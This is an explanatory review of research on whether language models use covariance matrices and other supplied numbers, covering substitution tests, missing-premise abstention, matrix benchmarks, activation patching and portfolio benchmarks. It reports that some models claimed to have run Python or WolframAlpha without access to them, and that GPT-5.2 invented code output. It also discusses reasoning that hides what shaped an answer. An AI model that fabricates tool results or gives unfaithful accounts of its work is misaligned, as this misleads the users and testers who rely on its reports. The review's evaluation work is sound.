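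The study's models all have fewer than 30 billion parameters and were already old when they were tested. A non-significant change also doesn't prove that there was no change. Still, the study shows how a substitution can change a question's difficulty along with its content. Exchanging A and C in the portfolio example avoids changing the difficulty. Running code doesn't always help, either. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that an approach based on running code was the least robust to new names and numbers. If a model translates a problem into code incorrectly, the computer carries out the wrong calculation.

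Newer tests use stronger models. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, built a system that extracts the calculation from a word problem, chooses new small numbers, recomputes the answer and rewrites the text. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, so the answer is 36. They gave the rewritten problems to three open models, with these accuracies:

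| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

MAWPS is a collection of shorter and simpler problems. The paper reports drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, measured from 100%. Barker and colleagues rewrote only problems that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form, so they used 100% as the starting point for all three models. That is probably too high for Gemma4, which had solved only 81.4% of the full set.

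Comparing the columns of the table is also inconclusive, because the selected problems are probably easier than the full set. All three models did better with the new numbers on MAWPS, but this is much more likely due to the selection than to the numbers themselves. The comparison lacks each model's accuracy on the original versions of the same 732 GSM8K problems. Rewriting was also difficult. Only 39% of the GSM8K problems passed the checks, and any faulty ones that passed would count as mistakes by the models.

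Models are more likely to fail on olympiad problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues describe templates they are building for 180 of these problems. In one, a program can vary a triangle's side lengths within limits and compute the new answer each time. Participants in the challenge try to predict, partly from a model's internal activity, whether a model that solves a problem will still solve it after such changes. In early trials, rephrasing the triangle problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and harmless typing errors in another problem lowered Gemini-3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

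Štefánik and colleagues chose these cases as examples, so they don't show how common such failures are. All the figures are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, a fall from six correct answers to three would happen by chance fairly often (p ≈ 0.37). The fall from ten to six is less likely to be chance, but it also looks more striking because it was picked as an example.

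On school problems, the concern from 2024 no longer applies to leading models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and calls the number-swapped problems saturated, meaning they are now too easy to reveal differences. The rerun also repeated the test with irrelevant remarks, and accuracy at first fell about as much as in 2024. The testers then removed remarks that a reasonable reader might have taken into account, such as one that an item had been "on sale for €12 each" the month before. On the remaining problems, the drop was 0 to 2 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

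The main filter was strict, keeping 117 of 945 remarks (about 12%). A second AI model doing the same job kept about 36%, so the boundary is a matter of judgement, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero under either filter. This matters when designing substitution tests, because a reply that looks like a failure may be a sensible reading of an unclear prompt.

Accuracy on altered problems also gives less information than the responses themselves. A wrong answer to the new version could be an arithmetic error or the answer to the old version. Only the second suggests that the model ignored the new numbers. Counting how many wrong answers match the original answer would separate the two cases without further testing.

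### Leaving out a number that the question needs

A tester can also withhold a necessary number and see whether the model notices. This missing-premise test resembles an ablation, but it counts declining to answer as correct. PortBench gives zero to a model that declines because the covariance is missing, while a confident guess may get 0.97.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, gave replies two to four times as long as usual when a question had a missing premise. The models often flagged the gap early, but then kept going back over the question and guessing what the user meant. Models not trained to reason this way gave shorter replies and identified the problem quickly.

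In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's working mentioned that information was missing and, separately, how often the model declined to answer. They used another language model to judge the working, and people checked a sample of its judgements. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking mentioned the missing information in 52.9% of cases but declined to answer in only 21.1%. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 45.3% and 18.6%. All the models they tested, including closed ones, declined to answer between 18.6% and 41.4% of the incomplete questions.

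Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to check first that they had all the information they needed, the Qwen model declined 65.8% of the incomplete questions and the DeepSeek model 52.7%. Training them to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it raised these rates to 72.4% and 88.5%, but the models then also failed to answer 5% to 8% of the complete questions.

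People seem to find unanswerable questions easier to recognise than models do. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used school problems with a single quantity removed, along with a broader set of unanswerable questions. The 83 participants whose answers they analysed could usually tell which questions were answerable, and spent about as long on those as on the unanswerable ones. All seven reasoning models did worse than the participants at recognising unanswerable questions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on.

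The comparison somewhat favours the participants, who saw examples beforehand and had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to decide for themselves to stop. Versions of the same models without the reasoning training offer a fairer comparison, and they were better at declining to answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that rewarding models for stopping once they had identified a gap improved their performance on unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average and shortened their working by 44%.

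Given these results, a model that returns neat weights without comment in an ablation may still have detected that the covariance matrix was missing. The tester would have to check the model's working, where it is provided. Even a model that requests the matrix, and so has identified it as necessary for the formula, may still calculate badly when given it.

A good design would withhold the covariance from two kinds of question. For two assets with no return floor, the answer usually depends on the covariance, so the response should request it or state an assumption. For XLY and STIP with the floor at 12.24%, the weight on XLY is 0.476 whatever the covariance is, so the response should give the answer. A model that flags the missing covariance only when it matters has worked out what the answer depends on, while one that flags it in both cases is probably reacting to the absence of a familiar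 item.

### When a correct response misleads

A model can change its portfolio weights correctly without optimising. In the example with A, B and C, it can add up each asset's row in the matrix and weight the assets in inverse proportion to the totals. Under the A–B matrix, the totals are 1.9, 1.9 and 1.0, which gives exactly the optimal weights (0.256, 0.256 and 0.487 after rounding). This shortcut also gives exactly the optimal weights under the B–C matrix, so its response is 1.

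The shortcut fails on a less regular matrix. If A and B keep their correlation of 0.9 and B and C are given one of 0.3, the correct portfolio drops B, which now overlaps with both of the others, and splits the money evenly between A and C. The shortcut still puts 0.260 in B, and its response to the change from the A–B matrix to this one is only 0.07. The shortcut does use the covariances, so a response of 1 correctly indicates use in the weaker sense. But it is weak evidence that the model has a general method, and testing for one requires many irregular matrices.

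The opposite mistake is to conclude from a weak response that the model ignored the numbers. A model given a correlation of −0.99 between two share funds, or a volatility of 40% for a fund of Treasury bills, may treat it as a likely typing error and rely on more usual values, as a careful analyst might. The tester can reduce this problem by replacing fund names with letters, keeping the values plausible and telling the model to take the estimates as given.

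Changing the numbers in several steps also helps. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies graded changes to the 100 source problems of GSM-Symbolic and records how each model fails as well as how often. In the portfolio example, a tester could raise the correlation between A and B from 0 to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which raises C's correct weight from 0.333 to 0.499. A model that ignores the matrix would give C the same weight at every step, while one that discounts extreme values would follow the correct weights at first and depart from them only near the end.

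## Reading the table, doing the arithmetic and handing it to code

If a model's portfolio weights don't follow the covariance matrix, the model may have misread the table, made an arithmetic mistake, or never attempted the calculation. A clearer layout might prevent misreading and a calculator might fix the arithmetic, but neither helps a model that gives a default answer without calculating. An ablation like PortBench's can't distinguish between these causes.

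A tester can separate them by asking several questions about the same matrix. For assets A and B, with variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 0.6, the questions might be:

| Question | Correct answer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| What is the covariance of A and B? | 0.6 | Finding one entry |
| What is each asset's covariance with a portfolio split evenly between them? | 0.8 for A, 2.3 for B | Multiplying each row by the weights |
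| Which weights minimise the variance? | 0.895 and 0.105 | Solving equations |

A model that gives the wrong covariance has trouble reading the table. One that finds entries and multiplies correctly but gets the weights wrong has trouble with longer calculations. A model that answers all three questions correctly can do the calculation, so if it returns equal weights when the same matrix appears in an ordinary portfolio question, it didn't attempt the calculation there.

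The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation, because entries the model has just written out may help it with the next answer. A real test also needs larger matrices and many entries from each. Covariance matrices are symmetric, so a model that confuses rows with columns still reports the right number, and the test misses the error. The test will usually catch a model that is off by one row.

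Another way to test whether a model reads the table correctly is to present the same numbers as a grid, as a list of rows, and as sentences such as "the covariance of A and B is 0.6". If accuracy changes with the layout, arithmetic alone can't explain the errors.

### Models that read a matrix but can't solve it

In *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. gave ten models 660 problems about matrices of whole numbers, 220 each for 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 matrices. The models had no access to code or other tools. All runs took place between December 2025 and May 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

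The benchmark has nine tasks. Two mainly test reading, by asking for the sum of the diagonal (the trace) and for the matrix with its rows and columns swapped (the transpose). Three test multiplication of a matrix by a vector, by another matrix, or by itself several times. Rank and nullity, which describe how many rows are independent of one another, require a sequence of row operations.

The two hardest tasks are determinants and eigenvalues. A determinant is a single number calculated from all the entries. For the covariance matrix of A and B, it is 1 × 4 − 0.6² = 3.64, but a 5×5 determinant written out in full has 120 terms. To find the eigenvalues of a 5×5 matrix, a model has to work out a determinant that contains an unknown and then solve the resulting fifth-degree equation.

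These are the 5×5 results:

| Model | Reading | Multiplication | Rank and nullity | Determinants | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 90% | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 3 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 54% | 0 of 30 |
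| Mistral-Large | 100% | 98.3% | 75% | 36% | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 12% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 83.3% | 60% | 4% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96.7% | 67.5% | 0% | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 0% | 0 of 30 |

Mistral-Large made no mistakes on the reading tasks and only one in 60 multiplication problems, but solved just 18 of 50 determinants and none of the eigenvalue problems. It could apply both methods to 3×3 matrices, where it had solved every determinant and 26 of 30 eigenvalue problems. Even o1 and Gemini, which got every determinant right, solved only one eigenvalue problem between them.

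None of the nine tasks is a portfolio problem, but determinants are probably the best guide, because the row operations used to compute them also solve the equations for minimum-variance weights. A model like Mistral-Large could therefore read a five-asset covariance matrix perfectly and still gain little from it. Determinants are a bit harsh as a test, though, because each answer is either right or wrong, while portfolio weights that are slightly off still score close to 1.

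### Where the calculations went wrong

Agarwal and colleagues used Gemini to find the earliest mistake in each of the 1,156 wrong replies. Its labels matched theirs on 92.6% of the 593 replies they checked by hand.

| Earliest mistake | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 33 | 123 | 114 |
| Other arithmetic error | 29 | 76 | 118 |
| Working abandoned or invented | 17 | 107 | 312 |
| Matrix misread | 8 | 15 | 47 |
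| Wrong method | 1 | 17 | 41 |
| Anything else | 12 | 56 | 30 |
| All failures | 100 | 394 | 662 |

Misreading was the first error in only 70 failures, or 6%. That figure is rough, because a second pass by the judge confirmed only 68% of the misreading labels at 5×5. But misreading could be the main problem only if 6% were a huge underestimate. Another 21 failures were replies that broke off before a final answer.

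On 5×5 matrices, the models abandoned or invented their working in 312 cases, nearly half of the failures. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a general shift from failed attempts to giving up, and suggest that a limit on working memory causes it. But 237 of the 312 cases were eigenvalue problems. On determinants, the task most like a portfolio problem, the models gave up or invented working in 72 of 265 failures, so most failures were still attempts that went wrong.

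Some of the invented working looked convincing. On eigenvalue problems, models often claimed to have used Python or WolframAlpha, which they couldn't access. GPT-5.2 wrote valid code and then made up the output. In 20 replies the models guessed the eigenvalues, and in 9 of these the guesses added up to the trace, as the true eigenvalues must. Only one set of guesses also had the right product, the determinant. A guess that matches the trace may be based on only the five diagonal entries and none of the other twenty, much like a portfolio rule that uses only the volatilities.

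### The same numbers in another layout

Nine of the models also received the matrices in three layouts: LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics), a nested list as in the programming language Python, and a grid with vertical bars between the numbers. With 5×5 matrices, GPT-4o got all 20 matrix-vector products right with LaTeX, but only 13 with the list and 12 with the grid.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute such drops to parsing, meaning the model fails to pick the numbers out of the text. But GPT-4o transposed all 20 matrices correctly in every layout, so it could still find and copy their entries. The layout may instead have disturbed how the model paired numbers while multiplying, or how it read the vector, which the transpose task doesn't include.

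The best layout for determinants depended on the model. GPT-5.2 solved 14 of 30 in LaTeX and 26 or 27 in the other layouts, while Mistral-Large solved 17 in LaTeX and 4 or 5 in the others. Gemini solved all 30 in every layout. Testing with only one layout would therefore badly underestimate either GPT-5.2 or Mistral-Large.

### Telling models which method to use

Two common ways to calculate a determinant are cofactor expansion and Gaussian elimination. Cofactor expansion breaks a 5×5 determinant into five 4×4 ones, breaks those up in turn, and combines the pieces with alternating signs. Gaussian elimination subtracts multiples of one row from the rows below it until every entry under the diagonal is zero, then multiplies the diagonal entries. Elimination takes far fewer operations. On 5×5 matrices, o1 and Gemini used elimination for more than 80% of the determinants, whereas GPT-4o and Llama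 always used expansion.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the choice of method explained the gap by instructing five of the weaker models to use elimination on problems they had got wrong. GPT-4o solved 1 of 49, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1 of 19, and Mistral-Large solved 7 of 26. Llama solved none of its 30, and Qwen2.5 solved none of its 50. The models usually set up the procedure correctly and then made a mistake within the first four row operations that involved fractions. Each later row depends on the earlier ones, so one wrong fraction makes the later rows wrong too.

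For four of the models, this is good evidence that the choice of method wasn't the obstacle. The evidence for Mistral-Large is less clear. It had failed all of these problems before, so its 27% could be a real improvement, but a second attempt with the original prompt might have produced the same result, and the experiment didn't include one. The experiment also left out the problems that Mistral-Large had solved, on which elimination might have made it worse.

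### What the architecture could do

Nine of the ten models got every 5×5 matrix-vector product right. In principle, enough products of this kind can find a minimum-variance portfolio without any elimination, through gradient descent, which improves a guess by small repeated steps. To minimise ½xᵀΣx + bᵀx, where Σ is the covariance matrix, each step replaces x with

x − γ(Σx + b)

where γ is a small step size. If every entry of b is −1, the x that minimises the expression is proportional to the minimum-variance weights, as long as none of them is negative.

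For A and B, the iteration starts at x = (0.5, 0.5) with γ = 0.2. Multiplying x by the matrix gives (0.8, 2.3), and adding b gives (−0.2, 1.3). Subtracting γ times this result from x gives the new x, (0.54, 0.24). Rescaling x to sum to one gives A a weight of 0.692. The weight is 0.875 after ten steps and 0.892 after twenty, close to the correct 0.895.

Tire, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Covariance-Aware Transformers for Quadratic Programming and Decision Making* that a transformer can carry out these steps exactly. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. They represent their input as a list of tokens, each with its own vector of numbers. Attention moves information between tokens. It compares one token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of other tokens, then adds up those tokens' "value" vectors, weighted by how well each key matches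 the query.

The construction uses one token for each row of the matrix, one for b and one for the current x. The query is x and each row is its own key, so comparing them gives the dot product of the row and x. For A's row this is 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Each row's value vector marks its position, so 0.8 goes into the first slot of the result and the 2.3 from B's row goes into the second. The token for b adds b. The network then multiplies the total by −γ and adds the result to x. Each layer performs one step, so twenty layers perform twenty steps. Other constructions add components to handle constraints.

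The proof shows that suitable settings exist. To test whether training can find a solution method, Tire and colleagues trained transformers on 50,000 random problems with five variables and three constraints. They scored the results by R², which is 1 for perfect solutions and 0 for always giving the average solution. The best network with linear attention, the simplified kind in the proof, scored 0.974, and the best with standard attention scored 0.935. With twenty variables and eight constraints, the best scores fell to 0.846 and 0.523, despite twice as much training data.

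### Portfolio results from a trained forecaster

Tire and colleagues then added covariance tokens to TimePFN, a transformer that forecasts time series, and trained it to choose portfolios of 16 assets with artificial returns. Their target was an "oracle" portfolio, the best choice for someone who already knows the next period's returns. A trading budget limits how much the weights can change from one period to the next, and a budget of 2 allows a complete change. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights, so lower is better:

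| Method | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0425 | 0.0479 | 0.0505 | 0.0586 |
| Trained without covariance tokens | 0.0408 | 0.0413 | 0.0445 | 0.0565 |
| Forecast, then exact solver | 0.0245 | 0.0345 | 0.0413 | 0.0553 |
| Trained with covariance tokens | 0.0323 | 0.0386 | 0.0410 | 0.0488 |

The covariance tokens reduced the error at every budget, although a program calculated them from the same 96 periods of returns that the model already received. The tokens contained no new information, so the model benefited from having the calculation done for it. Forecasting returns and passing them to an exact solver reduced the error further at small budgets, but not at the two largest in the table.

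It is less clear that the model used the covariances to balance risks. At a budget of 2, equal weights have an error of 0.0586, exactly what they would have, averaged over 16 assets, if the oracle always put all its money into one asset. Apparently the oracle just picked the asset that would do best next, and its penalty for variance was too small to matter. The tokens may instead have helped the model to forecast, or to judge how far to trust its forecasts, which is roughly the explanation Tire and colleagues favour.

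These results show that a transformer can calculate with a covariance matrix, but not that a chat model does. The networks trained on thousands of solved problems, while a chat model learns mostly from text, which may not produce the same weights. The networks also received each row as a vector of exact numbers. A chat model receives text, in which an entry such as 0.000151 may be split into several tokens. Finally, the proof covers linear attention, but most chat models use standard attention, which did much worse on the larger problems.

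### Written working as evidence

A chat model can also write out its calculation step by step, which lets the tester inspect it. The tester can easily check that the entries the model quotes match the matrix and that the final weights follow from the steps. If the model quotes 1, 4 and 0.6 for A and B, forms the fraction 3.4/3.8 and ends with 0.895, its working passes both checks.

Passing doesn't prove that the steps produced the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes steps that are merely consistent from steps that have a causal effect on the answer, and points out that consistent steps may be an after-the-fact explanation. To test for a causal effect, a tester can edit a step, for example by changing the covariance from 0.6 to −0.6, and let the model continue from there with the prompt unchanged. If the model ends with 0.742, its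 answer follows from the edited step. If it still ends with 0.895, the steps may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected the covariance from the matrix in the prompt, which is also a valid way to use the matrix.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied written working on additions of two to six digits in three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Each stage received working written by each of the others and had to give the final answer. Accuracy depended mainly on which stage had written the working, so the text itself affected the answers. All three stages did best with working from the final stage.

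Dalton also blocked the model's attention to one statement at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the final stage, blocking statements about carries (the 1 that moves to the next column in 47 + 38) changed the predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements. The model was similarly sensitive to statements about carries in the middle stage but had no comparable gain in accuracy, so a model can depend on its written steps without getting better answers from them.

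A model's written working can also leave out what influenced its answer. Dalton cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and, on newer reasoning models, by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which a hint in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. With portfolios, a model might recognise BIL as a Treasury bill fund, decide to weight it heavily, and then write out a calculation that produces that weight.

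### Looking inside the model

With an open model, researchers can examine the activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a particular fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which isn't surprising when it was in the prompt. A probe might well recover the covariance of A and B even if the model doesn't use it.

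Activation patching tests for a causal effect. *Test, then Route* (2026) describes the method: run the model on a base prompt and a donor prompt, copy activations from the donor run into the base run, and check whether the answer changes. In the portfolio example, the base prompt could give a covariance of 0.6 and the donor prompt −0.6. If copying a small set of activations moves the weight on A from 0.895 to 0.742, those activations carry the covariance to the answer.

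Dalton tried this on addition. The two problems in each pair differed in whether a 1 carried into a chosen column, and Dalton constructed them so that changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. Probes could read the carries from the activations. But when Dalton copied the activations from just before the model worked out that column, the model didn't give the predicted answer in any of the 64 pairs. A more elaborate method, which learns which part of the activations to swap, succeeded in 12.5% of pairs for the final training stage and 1.6% for the first.

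The model may still have used the carries. The information may have been spread over many positions, or Dalton may have patched the wrong ones, as the paper acknowledges. Some work has been more successful at locating arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies attention components in Llama 3, Olmo 2 and Gemma 2 models that bring the numbers to the end of the prompt, and looks for neurons in later layers that add individual digits. Still, if researchers can't yet reliably control a single carry, a failed patch on a covariance matrix would be weak evidence that the model wasn't using the matrix.

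Patching has worked better on simpler tasks. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had small Qwen3 models look up chains of facts about made-up names and write down each step. They then changed a step, either by editing the text or by patching the activations where the model had written it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, editing produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases and patching in 76.9%. Patching at random positions produced it in about 11%.

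Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps. Part of the gap between text editing and patching may come from patching itself, because patching the original fact in the prompt changed the answer in only 83% of cases. Model size and problem difficulty mattered more. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, patching succeeded in 68.4% of cases with two steps but only 29.7% with six, so the answer seemed to depend less on any one step as the working got longer.

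### When the model can run code

A few lines of code can find a minimum-variance portfolio for sixty assets in well under a second. A model with access to a solver therefore doesn't need to do the arithmetic. It uses the matrix if it copies the numbers correctly, poses the right problem and reports the result.

Copying becomes harder as the matrix grows, since the full table for sixty assets has 3,600 entries. *Large Language Model for Discrete Optimization Problems* (2026) reports that models sometimes leave out data when they write long inputs into a program, which then crashes. A single wrong digit may go unnoticed because the program can still run. The program can catch some of these errors by checking that the matrix is symmetric and that no portfolio has a negative variance. If the matrix is in a file, the program can load it directly, so the model doesn't have to copy it.

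A program can copy every number correctly and still solve the wrong problem. *OptArgus* (2026) lists many ways this happens, including a reversed objective. A program that maximised the variance for A and B would put everything into B, the riskier asset. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) notes that even a correct mathematical formulation can fail if the code omits a constraint or reports the wrong value. For instance, if the code omits the rule that weights sum to one, the minimum-variance portfolio holds nothing and has zero variance. *TriVAL* (2026) adds a separate validation step because code can run and return a solution to a problem that no longer matches the formulation.

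*NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models get all of this right. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write code for a solver from a description of an optimisation problem and, in most versions, separate tables of data. The score was 1 minus the relative error in the optimal value, or zero if the code didn't run. The highest average score across nine versions of the tasks was 0.77.

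Adding irrelevant data made little difference unless the extra columns resembled the ones the model needed. In the version where models also had to calculate some of the inputs, such columns raised the rate of undefined-name errors from 36.3% to 47.6%. Liu and colleagues also found models that calculated a value correctly but then failed to put it into the formulation.

The models had only one attempt, so they couldn't read an error message and fix the code, as a coding agent normally can. Seeing the error messages would probably help them fix many of the undefined names, but not a plausible number taken from the wrong column. The problems were also linear, with no covariance matrices. The scoring is fairly lenient. A program that left out the covariance of A and B would report a minimum variance of 0.8 instead of 0.958 and still score 0.84.

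Code makes it easier for a tester to tell whether a model used the matrix. The tester can compare the matrix in the program with the one in the prompt, and can run a substitution test on the program. The tester can check that the code ran by looking at the tool's logs. The reply alone isn't enough, because a model can invent output, as GPT-5.2 did. The tester should also compare the program's output with the weights in the reply, because the model can miscopy the result or replace it with a guess.

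## Whether supplied correlations shape full portfolio decisions

Investors see correlations alongside prices, news, a client's limits and existing holdings, and may have good reasons to rely little on the correlations. They seldom get a covariance matrix with a question that has one right answer. PortBench also simulates this kind of investing. In that simulation, the models can't run code and have to write out the portfolio weights themselves.

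### PortBench's simulated portfolios

At each decision date, Zhao and colleagues give a language model the last 60 trading days of price and return data, economic indicators such as interest rates, any available news and the current portfolio. They also supply correlation tables, which a program calculates from the same 60 days. Each of six asset classes (shares, bonds, commodities, real estate, cryptocurrencies and cash) has its own table, and another table covers the correlations between classes.

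The model then answers three separate prompts, in which it rates each asset's outlook, turns the ratings into buy, hold or sell signals, and chooses the weights. The correlation tables are in the prompts for the ratings and the weights. The prompts for the ratings and the signals also describe the investor as conservative, balanced or aggressive, so this description affects the weights only through the signals.

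The models can invest in up to 98 assets. The 43 shares alone have 903 pairwise correlations, compared with one in a two-asset question. In the main test, ten models make eleven monthly decisions in 2024 for each of the three kinds of investor, or 330 decisions in all.

### Equalising the weights inside each class

Zhao and colleagues compare each portfolio with a copy that has the same assets, the same total in each asset class and the same uninvested cash, but splits each class's total equally among the assets held in it. They estimate the volatility of both portfolios from returns up to the decision date, so the comparison doesn't rely on hindsight.

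Suppose a model puts 25% of the money into share X, 25% into Y and 10% into Z, and keeps 40% in cash. Each share has a daily volatility of 2%. X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, and Z is uncorrelated with both. In squared percentage points, the shares' own variances contribute 0.54 to the portfolio's variance and the covariance of X and Y contributes 0.40, so the portfolio's volatility is 0.97%. The copy holds 20% of each share. Its variances contribute 0.48 and its covariance contributes 0.256, so its volatility is 0.86%, which is 11.5% lower. The smaller covariance contribution accounts for 71% of the fall in variance.

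The real portfolios showed a similar pattern. Equalising the weights lowered the estimated volatility in 271 of the 330 decisions, and by 8.5% on average (95% interval 5.3% to 12.0%). Covariance between assets in the same class accounted for 76.4% of the average difference in variance, the assets' own variances for 23.5%, and covariance between classes for 0.1%. In one example, the portfolio from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro held 82 assets, including the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, whose correlation was 0.765. That pair contributed 2% of the portfolio's variance, and equalising the weights lowered the volatility by 8.0%.

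So the models usually took more correlated risk than their choice of assets and classes required. But the equalised copy doesn't use the correlations, so a model that ignored the tables and always split each class equally would match its copy exactly and show no avoidable risk. A model that used the correlations to reduce risk would have lower volatility than its copy. In the example with X, Y and Z, the best split of the 60% is 15.8% each in X and Y and 28.4% in Z, and equalising those weights would raise the volatility by 3.9%. The comparison therefore measures how much risk a model took, which is only indirectly related to whether it used the tables.

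### Flat weights or active positions

The first version of the PortBench paper instead called the portfolio weights near-uniform, attributed this to the models' inability to interpret covariance, and used it to explain why the models traded so little and rarely beat equal weighting. For the balanced investor, the models spread the money over 43 to 72 assets, kept every weight below 8%, and traded only 17.9% as much as the reference portfolio.

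In the current version, the portfolios' average distance from equal weighting is 0.306, so nearly 31% of the money would have to move to make the weights equal. Dropping 30 of 98 assets and holding the rest equally would give the same distance. The portfolios are active but still broad. Their average Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared weights, is 0.0207, the same as for about 48 equal holdings.

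The portfolios had looked flat partly because almost any broad portfolio looks uniform next to such a concentrated reference. In the current version, the reference holds 8 to 14 assets, and the largest takes between 24% and 72% of the money. The models still trade only about a fifth as much as the reference. But in the first version, one of the ten balanced portfolios had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in 2024, and five did after Zhao and colleagues put all portfolios through the same trading rules.

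Even exactly equal weights wouldn't have shown that a model can't read correlations. Sixty days of returns give poor estimates of the correlations among 98 assets, so a cautious investor might stay close to equal weights.

### Reasons to hold assets that move together

A model may accept correlated risk because it expects a higher return, and the results for the three kinds of investor fit this explanation. Equalising lowered volatility on average by 1.6% for the conservative investor, 9.6% for the balanced one and 14.4% for the aggressive one. The correlations on any given date were the same for all three, so an inability to use them doesn't explain why avoidable risk grew with the investor's appetite for risk.

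For the conservative investor, equalising would even have raised the average volatility of three models' portfolios, by 7.1% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 6.2% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and 1.2% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. These models may have used the correlations, but they may just have favoured less volatile assets, which requires only the volatilities.

Across the 30 combinations of model and investor in 2024, portfolios further from equal weighting tended to be more volatile (rank correlation 0.66) but also to have higher Sharpe ratios relative to equal weighting (0.51), so the extra risk was not clearly a mistake. That may not hold in other years. In the 2015–16 stress period, the aggressive portfolios had lower Sharpe ratios than the conservative ones on average.

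The model may also be following its own earlier signals. If it has marked Nvidia, Broadcom and a technology fund as buys, following those signals means buying assets that move together. A model could take the correlation table into account and still give the signals more weight.

Zhao and colleagues tested how one step affects the next by replacing a step's output with the reference output and running the later steps again. In 110 balanced decisions from 2024, replacing the ratings raised the average score for the signals by 0.626 but the score for the weights by only 0.017, and it lowered the weights' score in 40 cases. In 190 decisions from stress periods, the weights' score rose by 0.088. Weights can change a lot without changing their score much, so these figures don't show how closely the models followed their signals. Zhao and colleagues made no such replacement in the correlation tables.

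### TradeArena and the "correlation blind spot"

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, makes a more direct claim about correlations. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro allocated money among 51 US shares over 40 hourly steps in a test system called TradeArena. After each reply, a program called a risk gate cut back positions that broke its limits.

At one step, GPT-5.5's proposed allocation put a combined 160% of the portfolio's value into Alphabet's two classes of shares, GOOGL and GOOG, which had a correlation of 0.994. The gate reduced this to 9.5%. At another step, the model's proposed allocation put the same total into the oil companies Exxon Mobil and Chevron. Gemini's largest combined allocations of this kind were 100%, for the two Alphabet share classes and for the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's. The models' written reasons were mostly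 about individual companies and rarely mentioned diversification. Xue calls this a correlation blind spot.

It is unclear whether the models received any correlations. Xue says that the experiment supplies "51-by-51 covariance context" but does not say whether this was in the prompt, and does not reproduce the prompt. According to TradeArena's benchmark page, the release does not include the raw prompts. In a related weekly task, the models received prices and trading volumes, the state of the portfolio and feedback on earlier decisions. If the hourly prompt was similar, the models had no correlation table to ignore. The experiment would then test whether they can infer correlations from prices, or from the fact that GOOGL and GOOG are shares in the same company.

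Xue also cites the number of times the gate intervened, which was 2,924 for GPT-5.5, 1,200 for Gemini and 357 for a minimum-variance optimiser. But a buy-and-hold portfolio with nearly equal weights triggered 2,040 interventions, more than Gemini. According to TradeArena's documentation, the gate checks the size of each position, the model's confidence, total exposure and turnover, but not correlations.

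The models' portfolios were also more concentrated than the optimiser's, with Herfindahl indices of 0.045 for GPT-5.5 and 0.035 for Gemini, compared with 0.023 for the optimiser. However, a simple rule-based strategy reached 0.062, and the index is calculated from the portfolio weights without using the correlations.

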